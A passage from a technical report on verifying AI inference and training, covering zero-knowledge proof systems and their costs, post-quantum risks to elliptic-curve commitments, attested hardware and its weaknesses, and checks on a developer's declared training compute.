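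A proof of training has to cover two more computations in each step, the backward pass and the weight update. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to find each weight's gradient, which measures how the error would change if that weight increased slightly. The update then changes the weights to reduce the error. The simplest rule subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from each weight, so with a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 0.2 becomes 0.500 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.480.

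The backward pass consists mostly of matrix products, so sumcheck works here too, but the witness has to include the gradients. Developers often use update rules that keep running averages of past gradients. The developer has to commit to these averages as well, or it could alter them between steps.

The training steps also have to form a chain. Each proof links a commitment to the old weights with a commitment to the new ones, and the verifier checks that each step starts with the commitment that ended the previous step. Each batch of training examples also has to match the committed dataset. Xia and colleagues describe a system that folds the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for the whole run.

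Fixed-point rounding causes more trouble in training than in a single forward pass. At a scale of 65,536, the smallest possible change to a weight is about 0.000015. A learning rate of 0.0001 and a gradient of 0.01 give an update of 0.000001, which would become zero if the system rounded to the nearest step. A finer scale would help, but a fixed-point run would probably still end with different weights from a floating-point run. A developer therefore can't prove how it made the original model simply by repeating the old run in fixed point.

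Some systems cover a narrower part of training. With low-rank adaptation, the developer trains a small add-on and leaves the base model unchanged, so the developer can reuse the commitment to the base weights at every step. The witness for one step on a 7-billion-parameter model still takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory, summed over all the layers, according to Xia and colleagues. Another system proves that training followed differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the model. It checks that each step capped the influence of individual examples and added the declared amount of random noise.

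### What the proof assumes

The secrecy of the weights and the soundness of the proof depend on different assumptions. In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the random multiple added to each row makes that row's commitment equally consistent with every possible row of weights, so no amount of computing power could recover the weights from the commitment alone.

Soundness depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the multiplier given a point on the curve and a multiple of that point. Nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer. A developer that could do it could find a second set of weights with the same commitment and prove results about whichever set suited it. It could do the same if it secretly knew how the starting points were related, so the parties have to generate those points without anyone learning this. Published proofs also rely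 on a hash function whose output the developer cannot control.

A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem. According to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, Google has found a much better quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic curves. Google kept the algorithm secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that it has one. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* reports another company's estimate that a machine with roughly 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a widely used curve called P-256. Liang and colleagues use a different curve, but its security also depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard to solve.

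Such a machine would allow forgery, but it would not reveal the weights inside old commitments of this type. If a regulator checked a proof in 2026 and kept a reliable record of the check, the result would still be valid in 2040, but a proof that first appeared in 2040 could be a forgery. Commitments that have to last are most at risk, because a developer could commit to one model now and later answer questions about another.

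### The post-quantum statements of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies issued a joint statement about discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. The Journal's *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) quotes the statement as saying that the discoveries "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use" but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) points out that the agencies did not name the affected systems. In a separate release, NSA (2026) urged operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

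In a joint statement, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's guidance and supported moving to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible". Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The statements are therefore a reason to plan a replacement for elliptic-curve proofs, but not to reject the proofs that developers produce today.

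The standards cover encryption and digital signatures but not polynomial commitments, so a developer could follow all of the companies' advice and still use a proof that a quantum computer could forge. The advice applies more directly to the signatures on compute logs and chip attestations. The NSA warns that the algorithms used for firmware signatures and a chip's built-in security keys may be hard to update during the device's life. A verifier that buys such hardware now could be stuck with those algorithms for years.

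Governments may also find elliptic-curve proofs harder to adopt. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and the federal government has moved its deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030. A decade-long verification agreement would run well past both dates.

Xia and colleagues describe the choice of commitment as largely independent of the sumcheck part of the proof, so a developer could keep sumcheck and change the commitment. One possible replacement uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two days before the agencies' statement, Anthropic published theoretical results on lattice cryptography. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), that the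 results had no practical effect on today's security systems. It said they lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, which two of the post-quantum standards rely on, and raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

Hash-based commitments combine error-correcting codes with Merkle trees, without using elliptic curves or lattices, and cryptographers expect them to resist quantum computers. Xia and colleagues compared elliptic-curve and hash-based commitments on a single transformer block. The hash-based proof was faster to produce and check but larger, at about 6.6 megabytes compared with under 1 megabyte. It also used a smaller field, so the commitment alone may not explain these differences. Xia and colleagues found no hash-based system that could prove a large language model from end to end.

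## What zero-knowledge proofs cost for large models

Two hash-based systems that can prove a large language model's computation from end to end appeared in November 2026. Anthropic released FlashProve, and Solberg (2026) described a system from MoonMath.ai in *Sable*. Both are much faster than earlier systems. In 2024, proving one 2,048-token pass through a model with 13 billion weights took more than 13 minutes. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on a model with 400 billion weights. It still uses 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model on the same text, and proofs of training require far more computation.

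### Reported costs

Nearly all published performance figures come from the people who built the systems. Xia and colleagues compiled most of the figures below. The Kaizen figure comes from Liang and colleagues, and the FlashProve figure comes from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The A100 and H100 are two generations of Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models.

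| System | Date | Task | Model and hardware | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights; one A100 | 803 seconds |
| Kaizen | 2024 | One training step | VGG-11, an image-recognition network | 882 seconds |
| zkGPT | 2025 | One pass, probably over 32 tokens | GPT-2; server without a GPU | 21.8 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 2026 | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion weights; one A100 | 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times the plain step |
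| DeepProve | 2026 | Whole generated answers | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 (124 and 270 million weights); servers without a GPU | 174 and 86 tokens a minute |
| Attestable | August 2026 | Inference on a 16,000-token text | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights; one H100 | 53 tokens a second (vendor's claim) |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Requests of 1,024 tokens | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights; one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
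| Sable | November 2026 | 4,096 tokens, not zero-knowledge | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights; one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds |

These rows are not directly comparable. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports proving GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, compared with 803 seconds for zkLLM. But zkLLM's proof covers 2,048 tokens, and Xia and colleagues infer from the size of the matrices that zkGPT's covers only 32. On that estimate, zkLLM took 0.39 seconds per token and zkGPT took 0.68, even though zkLLM's model was about 100 times larger. zkLLM also ran on a GPU and zkGPT did not, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

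The length of the text also matters. For each token, a transformer performs a step called attention, which draws on all the earlier tokens, so the total work of attention grows with the square of the length. Solberg puts attention at about half of Sable's work at 16,384 tokens. FlashProve's tests stop at 1,024 tokens, where attention is a much smaller share of the work. Llama 4 Maverick is also a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each token, so FlashProve has to prove the work of about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights per token.

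Proofs differ in how much of a model's reply they check. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that each proof in FlashProve's main benchmark checked a single generated token, although checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to the speed. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the rule for stopping and any random sampling, but it reveals some values from the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak the weights of a closed model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

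The slowdown depends on what the proof is compared with. FlashProve's figure of 72 to 94 times is measured against vLLM, a popular program for serving models, running on eight H100s. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that the comparison is with prefill, in which the model processes a finished text all at once. Generating a reply token by token is slower. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) says that prefill often handles three to five times as many tokens per second. If that ratio held here, the proof would take very roughly 15 to 30 times as long as generating the reply.

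### Attestable's claim

Attestable, a start-up, announced $20 million in funding on 11 August 2026. In its launch post, the company said that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible" and that it had solved the problem. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an outside review published soon afterwards, compared this claim with the company's more modest technical post. There, Attestable called its benchmarks "alpha results", limited texts to 16,000 tokens and said that its system converts matrix products to 8-bit integers.

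The post did not name the proof system or include a soundness analysis, so outsiders could not assess its security claims. As of 12 August, noze had also found nothing public that would let a third party repeat the benchmarks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic's technical report still noted in November that Attestable had published no code. No independent test of the claim seems to exist.

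Sable's results make Attestable's claimed speed more believable, but they don't show that Attestable's proofs are sound or private. Sable proved a 16,384-token text on a model of similar size in 398 seconds, or about 41 tokens a second, compared with Attestable's 53. For four texts of about 4,000 tokens each, Sable reached 65 tokens a second, compared with Attestable's claimed 77. Solberg has published the code, so others can check Sable's figures. But the two systems ran on different GPUs, and Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge.

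### Where the cost comes from

Chip makers design AI chips to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers quickly, but elliptic-curve proofs use field elements of about 256 bits. A processor that works in 32-bit pieces has to split each element into eight, so one multiplication becomes 64 smaller ones, plus the work of bringing the result back into the field's range. Xia and colleagues add that, until very recently, proving software did not use tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that do most of the matrix multiplication in AI.

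Newer systems use smaller fields. Sable's *p* is just under 2<sup>31</sup>, so each element fits into one 32-bit piece, but ordinary values then come close to wrapping around. A sum of 2<sup>15</sup> products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2<sup>29</sup>, and the total in a softmax can reach 2<sup>30</sup>. Solberg had to limit every intermediate value so that none wraps, because a developer could otherwise pass off false arithmetic as true.

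Table lookups have the same problem. A proof for a 16,384-token text needs about 7 × 10<sup>11</sup> lookups, while *p* is about 2 × 10<sup>9</sup>. If a developer used a false table entry exactly *p* times, the entry would contribute *p*/(*β* + 6) to the lookup sum. This equals 0 because *p* counts as 0 in this field, so the check would miss the false entry. Sable avoids this by splitting the lookups into groups of fewer than *p*.

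The witness is also far larger than the model. For that 16,384-token text, Sable must commit to about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> values, or nearly 20 for every weight. At four bytes each, they would fill 2.4 terabytes, while the weights in their usual 16-bit form take 64 gigabytes. Neither the GPU nor the computer around it can hold all this at once, so Sable works on one layer at a time and recalculates values it would otherwise have to store.

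Committing to so many values can be very slow. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based system that needed 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to 2<sup>28</sup> values and prove a result about them. At that rate, 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> values would take about 12 days. Sable's whole proof takes less than seven minutes, so the choice of commitment scheme and a fast GPU greatly affect how long a proof takes.

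### What Xia, Xu and Wang measured

Xia and colleagues measured which steps take the most time in six proving systems: zkLLM, DeepProve, VeriLoRA and three that they tested on smaller tasks. They divided the running time into eight categories, including witness generation, sumcheck, lookups, commitment and opening. They usually reported the median of three runs after one warm-up run, but they ran some of the longest tests only once. The systems differ in security and number format, so Xia and colleagues compared each category's share of the running time instead of absolute speeds.

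The slowest step varied between systems. Sumcheck took 80 to 85 per cent of Expander's time when proving one transformer block, while commitments took 56 per cent of ZKTorch's. In zkLLM, the breakdown changed with the length of the text. Opening commitments took the most time at 1,024 tokens, at 36 per cent, and generating the witness took 44 per cent at 2,048 tokens.

VeriLoRA shows that intermediate values take up more of the work relative to weights as texts get longer. Opening the commitments to the weights of a 7-billion-weight model took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048, because the weights were the same. Opening the commitments to the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds for 2,048. A developer can spread the fixed time for the weights over more tokens, but the time for the intermediate values keeps growing.

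Memory usually determined whether a proof was possible, and had less effect on how long it took. One VeriLoRA step for a 13-billion-weight model, with 2,048 tokens, needed 45 gigabytes by the software's own count, which was too much for a 40-gigabyte A100. On an 80-gigabyte A100, the proof finished in 327 seconds. DeepProve needed 60 gigabytes of ordinary computer memory at 64 tokens and 260 at 1,024, for a model with only 270 million weights. Moving data accounted for at most 8 per cent of the proving time wherever the researchers could measure it.

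The tests also help show how far to trust the published figures. On similar hardware, DeepProve reached 57 tokens a minute, close to the 64 its developers reported for the same setting. The gap was larger for zkLLM. Xia and colleagues timed one layer of a 7-billion-weight model and estimated that all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes, nearly twice the published time for a 13-billion-weight model. They used a different version of the software and a slower type of A100, so the gap may not mean that the published figure was wrong.

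Tests of the zkLLM code revealed a more serious problem. If someone changed only the weights, the proof still passed, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. A complete proof would have to check that link, and might take longer.

### Proving 2,000 tokens

A language model generates one token at a time, so the obvious method is to prove a separate pass for each token. At zkLLM's 803 seconds per pass, 2,000 tokens would take

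2,000 × 803 = 1,606,000 seconds,

or more than 18 days. Karvonen and colleagues add another 23 days for repeating the commitment to the weights, at 986 seconds each time. The weights don't change between tokens, however, so one commitment of about 16 minutes is enough.

The developer can avoid most of the 18 days too. Once the reply is finished, a single pass over the prompt and reply gives the model's scores at every position. The developer proves that pass and shows that each token in the reply is the one the model would have chosen, given the text before it. If the prompt and reply fit into 2,048 tokens, the pass takes about 13 minutes at zkLLM's speed, plus some time to check the choices. Gailly and colleagues use this approach in DeepProve and raised its speed to 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines.

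### Proving a 90-day training run

The same shortcut doesn't work for training, because each step changes the weights on which the next one depends. VeriLoRA's developers report that a proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the plain fine-tuning step. At that ratio, proving a 90-day run on the hardware that carried it out would take

90 × 1,000 = 90,000 days,

or about 246 years. To finish the proof in another 90 days, a developer that trained on 20,000 chips would need 20 million.

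This is only an illustration, since the ratio comes from fine-tuning a small add-on with one GPU. Pre-training changes all the weights, so the developer would have to commit to a new set after every step, which would probably make the ratio worse. Better proving systems would improve it.

Xia and colleagues measured a much higher ratio for VeriLoRA, up to 11,100 for a 7-billion-weight model, but this looks doubtful. Their proof took 253 seconds, so that ratio implies a plain step of 0.023 seconds. A fine-tuning step of this size needs about 4 operations per weight per token, or 5.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP for 2,048 tokens. An A100 peaks at about 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second for this kind of arithmetic, so the step should take at least 0.18 seconds. Their plain step may have covered only part of the model. A 0.18-second step would give a ratio of about 1,400, reasonably close to the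 developers' own figure.

### What developers can afford now

Proofs are already cheap enough to use in auditing a model's answers. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request with Sable at 6.4 cents. At that rate, 1,000 requests would cost $64, and proving them would take one GPU about 26 hours. If the weights must stay secret, FlashProve could prove 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in under three hours on one H100, after a one-off commitment step that takes about 39 minutes. The proofs would fill about 19 gigabytes, and an auditor with a 24-thread processor could check them in just under five hours.

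Both systems prove an integer version of the model. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point model matched those of FlashProve's integer model at every token, so the developer would have to serve the integer version. That version may be good enough to sell, since Sable's integer versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But customers would have to accept a slightly different model, and the developer would have to rebuild its serving software around it.

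Proving every reply is too expensive for most services. At FlashProve's rate, a company that used 10,000 GPUs for prompt processing would need at least 700,000 more. It would do better to prove a random sample, chosen after it has sent the replies. Proving one reply in a thousand would add 7 to 9 per cent to the computing it uses for prompt processing. If the company used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of a million requests, the sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one reply from that model.

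Song proposes sampling within each reply instead. The developer runs its normal floating-point model and later proves randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, allowing for small rounding differences. This removes the need for an integer version, but with the default settings, a developer could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to 10 per cent would require 6.6 times as many samples. Song's prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and the proof that its faster version keeps everything secret is still incomplete.

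Proving fine-tuning is practical if the run is short. At VeriLoRA's reported speed, 1,000 steps with a proof would take between 34 and 69 hours on one GPU, compared with a few minutes without one. A hospital that had paid for a model trained on its own records might accept that delay. At 100,000 steps, the proof would take at least 141 days.

Long answers are still difficult to prove. Infobae lists FlashProve's 1,024-token limit among the restrictions that Anthropic acknowledges. Models that write out long reasoning often go well past this limit before they answer, and the proof would have to cover the reasoning too. Delay is another problem. Solberg reports that FlashProve processes requests in batches of 24. At 111 tokens a second, a batch takes nearly four minutes. This hardly matters to an auditor, but it would hold up a customer who wants the proof before acting on the answer.

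### What faster provers and hardware could change

Proving times have fallen quickly. Solberg calculates that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than zkLLM did two years earlier, although some of the improvement comes from a newer GPU and from leaving out zero knowledge. The gap between FlashProve and VerInf, another system that Anthropic examined, is even larger. According to Infobae, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Llama model that FlashProve handles at about 110 tokens a second.

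Specialized hardware may speed up proofs less than its makers' figures suggest. If opening commitments takes 26 per cent of the proving time, a chip that did this instantly would make the whole proof only 1.35 times faster. Xia and colleagues describe a system that made sumcheck almost 8 times faster but the complete proof at most 1.64 times faster. Only three of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed had been tested on neural networks, none of which was a language model. Proof systems also change so fast that a chip made for one method could be out of date before it goes on sale.

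Xia and colleagues see more promise in training and serving models in integer arithmetic that suits the proof. The GPU would then produce much of the witness as it trained or ran the model, and the developer would not have to repeat the calculation in another format.

With another tenfold improvement, a proof like FlashProve's would cost 7 to 9 times as much as processing the text, which some customers might pay for a medical or legal answer. Proofs of training are much further from being practical. Even if proving a run took 10 times as long as the training itself, down from 1,000, a 90-day run would take two and a half years to prove on the same hardware. Xia and colleagues therefore suggest that developers commit to the intermediate states of a run as it happens and prove only randomly chosen steps.

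## Using attested hardware instead of a proof

Even FlashProve's proofs take far more chip time than running the model. In tests from 2025 and 2026, serving a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) usually reduced its speed by only 1 to 27 per cent. A TEE can also run the ordinary floating-point model, so the developer doesn't need a separate copy for the proof. But the verifier has to trust the chip's maker and everyone who can access the machine.

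### From the factory key to the released secret

Attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer fuses into each chip at the factory. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, neither the machine's operator nor its software can read the key in the company's Blackwell GPUs. The fused key certifies a second key, which signs attestation reports, and a chain of certificates links them to the manufacturer. Without those certificates, a verifier would know only that some key had signed the report, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

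When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a protected register:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece)

Suppose the pieces are the firmware (the low-level software that starts the hardware), the operating system and the program that runs the model. Changing one byte of the firmware changes the first value and therefore every value after it. Software that runs later can add to the register, but it can't restore an earlier value. The final value is called the measurement.

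The verifier then sends the machine a fresh random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number, the measurement and the firmware versions. The random number prevents the operator from passing off an old report as a new one. The report can also include a public key that the attested program has just generated.

The verifier checks the certificates and the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. If the developer has published the source code and the build is reproducible, the verifier can compile the code itself, get an identical file and calculate the hash. Gloria Z notes that few builds are fully reproducible. Companies often rely instead on an outside build service, which signs a statement about how it made the file.

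The parties release their secrets only after checking the attestation report. The developer's secret might be the key to its encrypted weights, and the verifier's might be private test data. Each party encrypts its secret with the public key in the report, so that only the attested program can read it. The program then outputs only the agreed result. Both parties have to approve the program beforehand, because it will have access to both secrets.

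The CPU's protected area does not extend to GPUs, so each GPU has its own key and produces its own report. Cloud companies use a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system running inside the CPU's TEE. Software in the virtual machine collects the GPU reports and adds them to the CPU's. The CPU and GPUs encrypt the data they exchange. Nvidia's B200 and B300 systems extend the protection to groups of up to eight GPUs. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it does not delay individual requests.

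### Measured overheads

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same machine with confidential computing on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor of this technology. With confidential computing on, a model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5 per cent of its speed on four B200s and about 3 per cent on eight.

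The GPUs did arithmetic at almost full speed, and most of the delay came from encrypting data passed between chips. Each instruction from the CPU to a GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid combined the instructions into one package, the step took 4 per cent longer than without protection. Many operators will not have made such changes, and standard software on a single GPU lost 35 to 39 per cent of its speed.

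Other tests mostly found higher costs than the tuned Blackwell results:

- Nvidia lost between 1 and 7.5 per cent on its B300. Only two of its 14 settings reached the 98 per cent of normal speed that it advertises.
- Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4 to 8 per cent on the older H100. CPUs alone lost less than 10 per cent in most tests, but 12 to 24 per cent when the model ran across two processors.
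- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on a single H100. They report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for two models, but they divide by the slower speed. Measured against normal speed, as in the other tests, the losses are about 15 and 17 per cent.
- Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found losses of 13 to 27 per cent on Blackwell GPUs, even though a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed.

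The software and the workload matter as much as the chip. In one series of tests by Asad and Grunseid, the loss was 14.4 per cent for replies of 256 tokens and 1.1 per cent for replies of 2,048. A developer would therefore have to measure the loss on its own service.

The slowdown for training is less settled. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average with protection as without it. One model took 41.6 times as long, but sending the data in larger batches reduced this to about 3 times. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured only 10 to 13 per cent extra time for two models, and 24 per cent for one of them in an 8-bit format. The two studies used different models and software, so the newer hardware may account for only part of the improvement.

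Neither result covers frontier pre-training, which uses thousands of servers. Nvidia's protected mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so data going to another server has to pass through both machines' CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown. An industry standard now in development could allow direct transfers in protected mode, but the hardware and drivers they tested did not yet support it.

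The detour also matters for serving very large models. Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a group of eight has about 1.5 terabytes. A model with several terabytes of weights would have to run across more than one group.

### What a valid report shows

A valid attestation report shows that code with a certain hash started on a chip holding a certain key. This connects a developer's records to a physical machine, which a commitment alone cannot do. The same mechanism could support safety evaluations or automatic checks on users' requests. But the hash does not show whether the code does what people think it does. If a program is supposed to log every training step but a bug makes it skip some, the chip will still produce a valid report for the faulty program.

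The measurement may also leave out something important. Gloria Z describes an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits identified incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities. If a setting can switch off a safeguard and the machine doesn't hash that setting, the measurement is the same whether the safeguard is on or off. The measurement is also taken at start-up, so an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the operating system could change the program without changing the measurement.

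The attestation report also does not rule out other machines. Even on the same machine, the operator could start a second virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring, and neither virtual machine could detect the other. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. If 1 per cent of that capacity went unreported, it would perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 116 days, even if every report from the other 99 per cent were genuine.

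An ordinary report doesn't reliably identify the machine's owner either. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud provider. A verifier could then reject reports from machines whose owners it doesn't recognize.

### What the verifier has to trust

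The manufacturer's keys are the most sensitive part of the system. Anyone who can issue certificates in the manufacturer's name can sign reports for any code, even without a chip. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer to guard those keys, refuse governments that ask for them, and build the chip as described.

The verifier also has to trust the firmware, which often needs patching. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a missing check that could let someone with administrator rights interfere with protected virtual machines on some processors. AMD has provided or planned updates. A report from an unpatched machine would still have a valid signature, so the verifier needs an up-to-date list of safe firmware versions and has to reject reports from any other version. Researchers have also extracted secrets from TEEs using software alone.

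Physical access is a more serious problem. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere showed that they could defeat current Intel and AMD TEEs with physical access to the machine. Earlier attacks of this kind had worked only on older hardware. SecurityWeek reports that the new attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine.

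The vendors did not promise to fix the problem. Intel maintained in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks were outside the scope of its protection, and AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix in its bulletin of 28 October 2025. AMD has sometimes released updates for attacks it considers out of scope, as it did from December 2025 for another flaw that requires physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

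This position makes sense for the product the vendors sell. They designed TEEs mainly to protect a cloud customer from other software on the machine, including the cloud company's own administration tools. Locked cages and cameras guard against the occasional dishonest employee.

### Why custody matters more between states

An AI company that runs its own data centre could attack its own chips to deceive customers. But it would need specialists who could keep quiet, and it would risk its business to save some money on computing. A company that wanted to reassure customers could rent machines from an independent cloud provider, so that its own staff had no physical access to them.

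A state that wanted to break a treaty would have the chips in its own buildings, with as much time and laboratory equipment as it needed. It would also have far more to gain. If it extracted a signing key, it could produce reports for the approved program while the chips trained a forbidden model. The verifier could stop accepting the key only after discovering the theft. The state might also read any secret tests the verifier had sent to the machine.

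The manufacturers' nationality matters too. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, so China would have to believe that the US government had no access to their keys and had not asked them to build in a hidden weakness. The United States would have similar doubts about chips from Huawei. Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable.

She is still hopeful, partly because Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use TEEs in private AI services. Their customers are in effect paying for technology that inspectors could use later. She acknowledges, however, that a company gains little from making its product withstand a hostile state. Commercial demand will probably produce better software and more open code, but governments may have to pay for protection against physical attack.

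### Enclosures and separate devices

One way to counter physical attacks is to seal the hardware in a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows if someone has opened it. The seal would not reveal changes the owner made to the chip before closing the case, so both sides would have to inspect the hardware first. Harack and colleagues assume joint inspection followed by continuous monitoring. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing suitable server enclosures among the unsolved problems.

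Another proposal would put the checks in hardware that the chip manufacturer does not control. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are devices that could check compliance with agreed rules from beside the AI chips. They are "flexible" because the parties could change the rules later without replacing the hardware. Baker and colleagues group them with network taps. They describe a device that both sides examine and that then compares the traffic with what the developer declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing machines, but the strongest would require new hardware around the chip.

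Harack and colleagues expect separate devices to arrive sooner than new features inside AI chips. New chip features would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them, persuade rival states to accept them and then sell enough of the new chips to matter. The separate devices might take only several months of concentrated work. They do simpler tasks and don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so two states could build them together in an older factory.

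"Several months" is probably optimistic for a complete system. Harack and colleagues themselves say that the cost, difficulty and time needed to deploy network devices at scale are uncertain. The devices also need software that can establish, from the intercepted data, that a cluster ran only the declared work. Baker and colleagues call this an open research problem, and they expect that cheaters could evade both kinds of hardware check until such problems are much closer to being solved.

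Researchers also disagree about whether rivals could ever trust an advanced chip. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can feasibly verify the entire structure of a finished chip, and that methods that might do so would destroy it. Baker and colleagues treat comparing a scanned chip with its design files as a research problem that someone might solve.

If they are right, destroying a sample of chips to scan them could be enough. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so a cheat would probably have to alter many of them, and a random sample would then be likely to include some. This assumes that the scan would reveal the alteration. Scanning would not help if the published design itself contained a hidden flaw.

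Open chip designs would let more people look for such flaws. Gloria Z cites projects such as OpenTitan, which publishes designs for security chips, and says some open designs are already in commercial products, but these components are far simpler than an AI chip. She sees no settled solution to the manufacturers' control over the keys.

States could avoid relying on one manufacturer by using attested chips and separate network devices together, as Harack and colleagues suggest. If each missed 20 per cent of violations and their failures were independent, only 4 per cent of violations would escape both. But their failures would overlap to some extent, because both approaches rely on the same kind of hardware inspections and on a neutral data centre where neither side can read the other's data. A state that secretly gained control of that data centre could defeat both.

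## Checking the compute and procedure of a declared training run

When a developer declares a training run, it usually reports how much computing the run took. For a transformer, the standard estimate is

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass does about twice as much work, because it calculates gradients for both the weights and the intermediate values. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took roughly

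6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that the EU relies on self-reported totals. A developer could therefore make a run of this size appear to be under the threshold by reporting 4.1 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. Meta published Llama's weights, so anyone can count them, but outsiders can't count the tokens it was trained on.

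Chip records allow a rough check of the declared compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, the run took about 67 days, while a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have taken about 18 days. A developer that reported 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have to explain the other 49 days, perhaps by claiming that its chips managed only 10 per cent of their peak speed. The verifier needs evidence about the training itself to test that claim.

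### Shavit's snapshots and transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed combining a record made by the chips with one kept by the developer. At random moments, each chip's firmware would pause the chip and copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The times have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand. The developer would keep the copy, and the firmware would store the copy's hash where the developer could not change it.

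The developer would also keep a training transcript containing the settings, the random seed, the data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved during training. At first the verifier would get only hashes of the transcript. When an inspector found a snapshot's hash on a chip, the developer would have to identify the transcript of the run that produced the snapshot.

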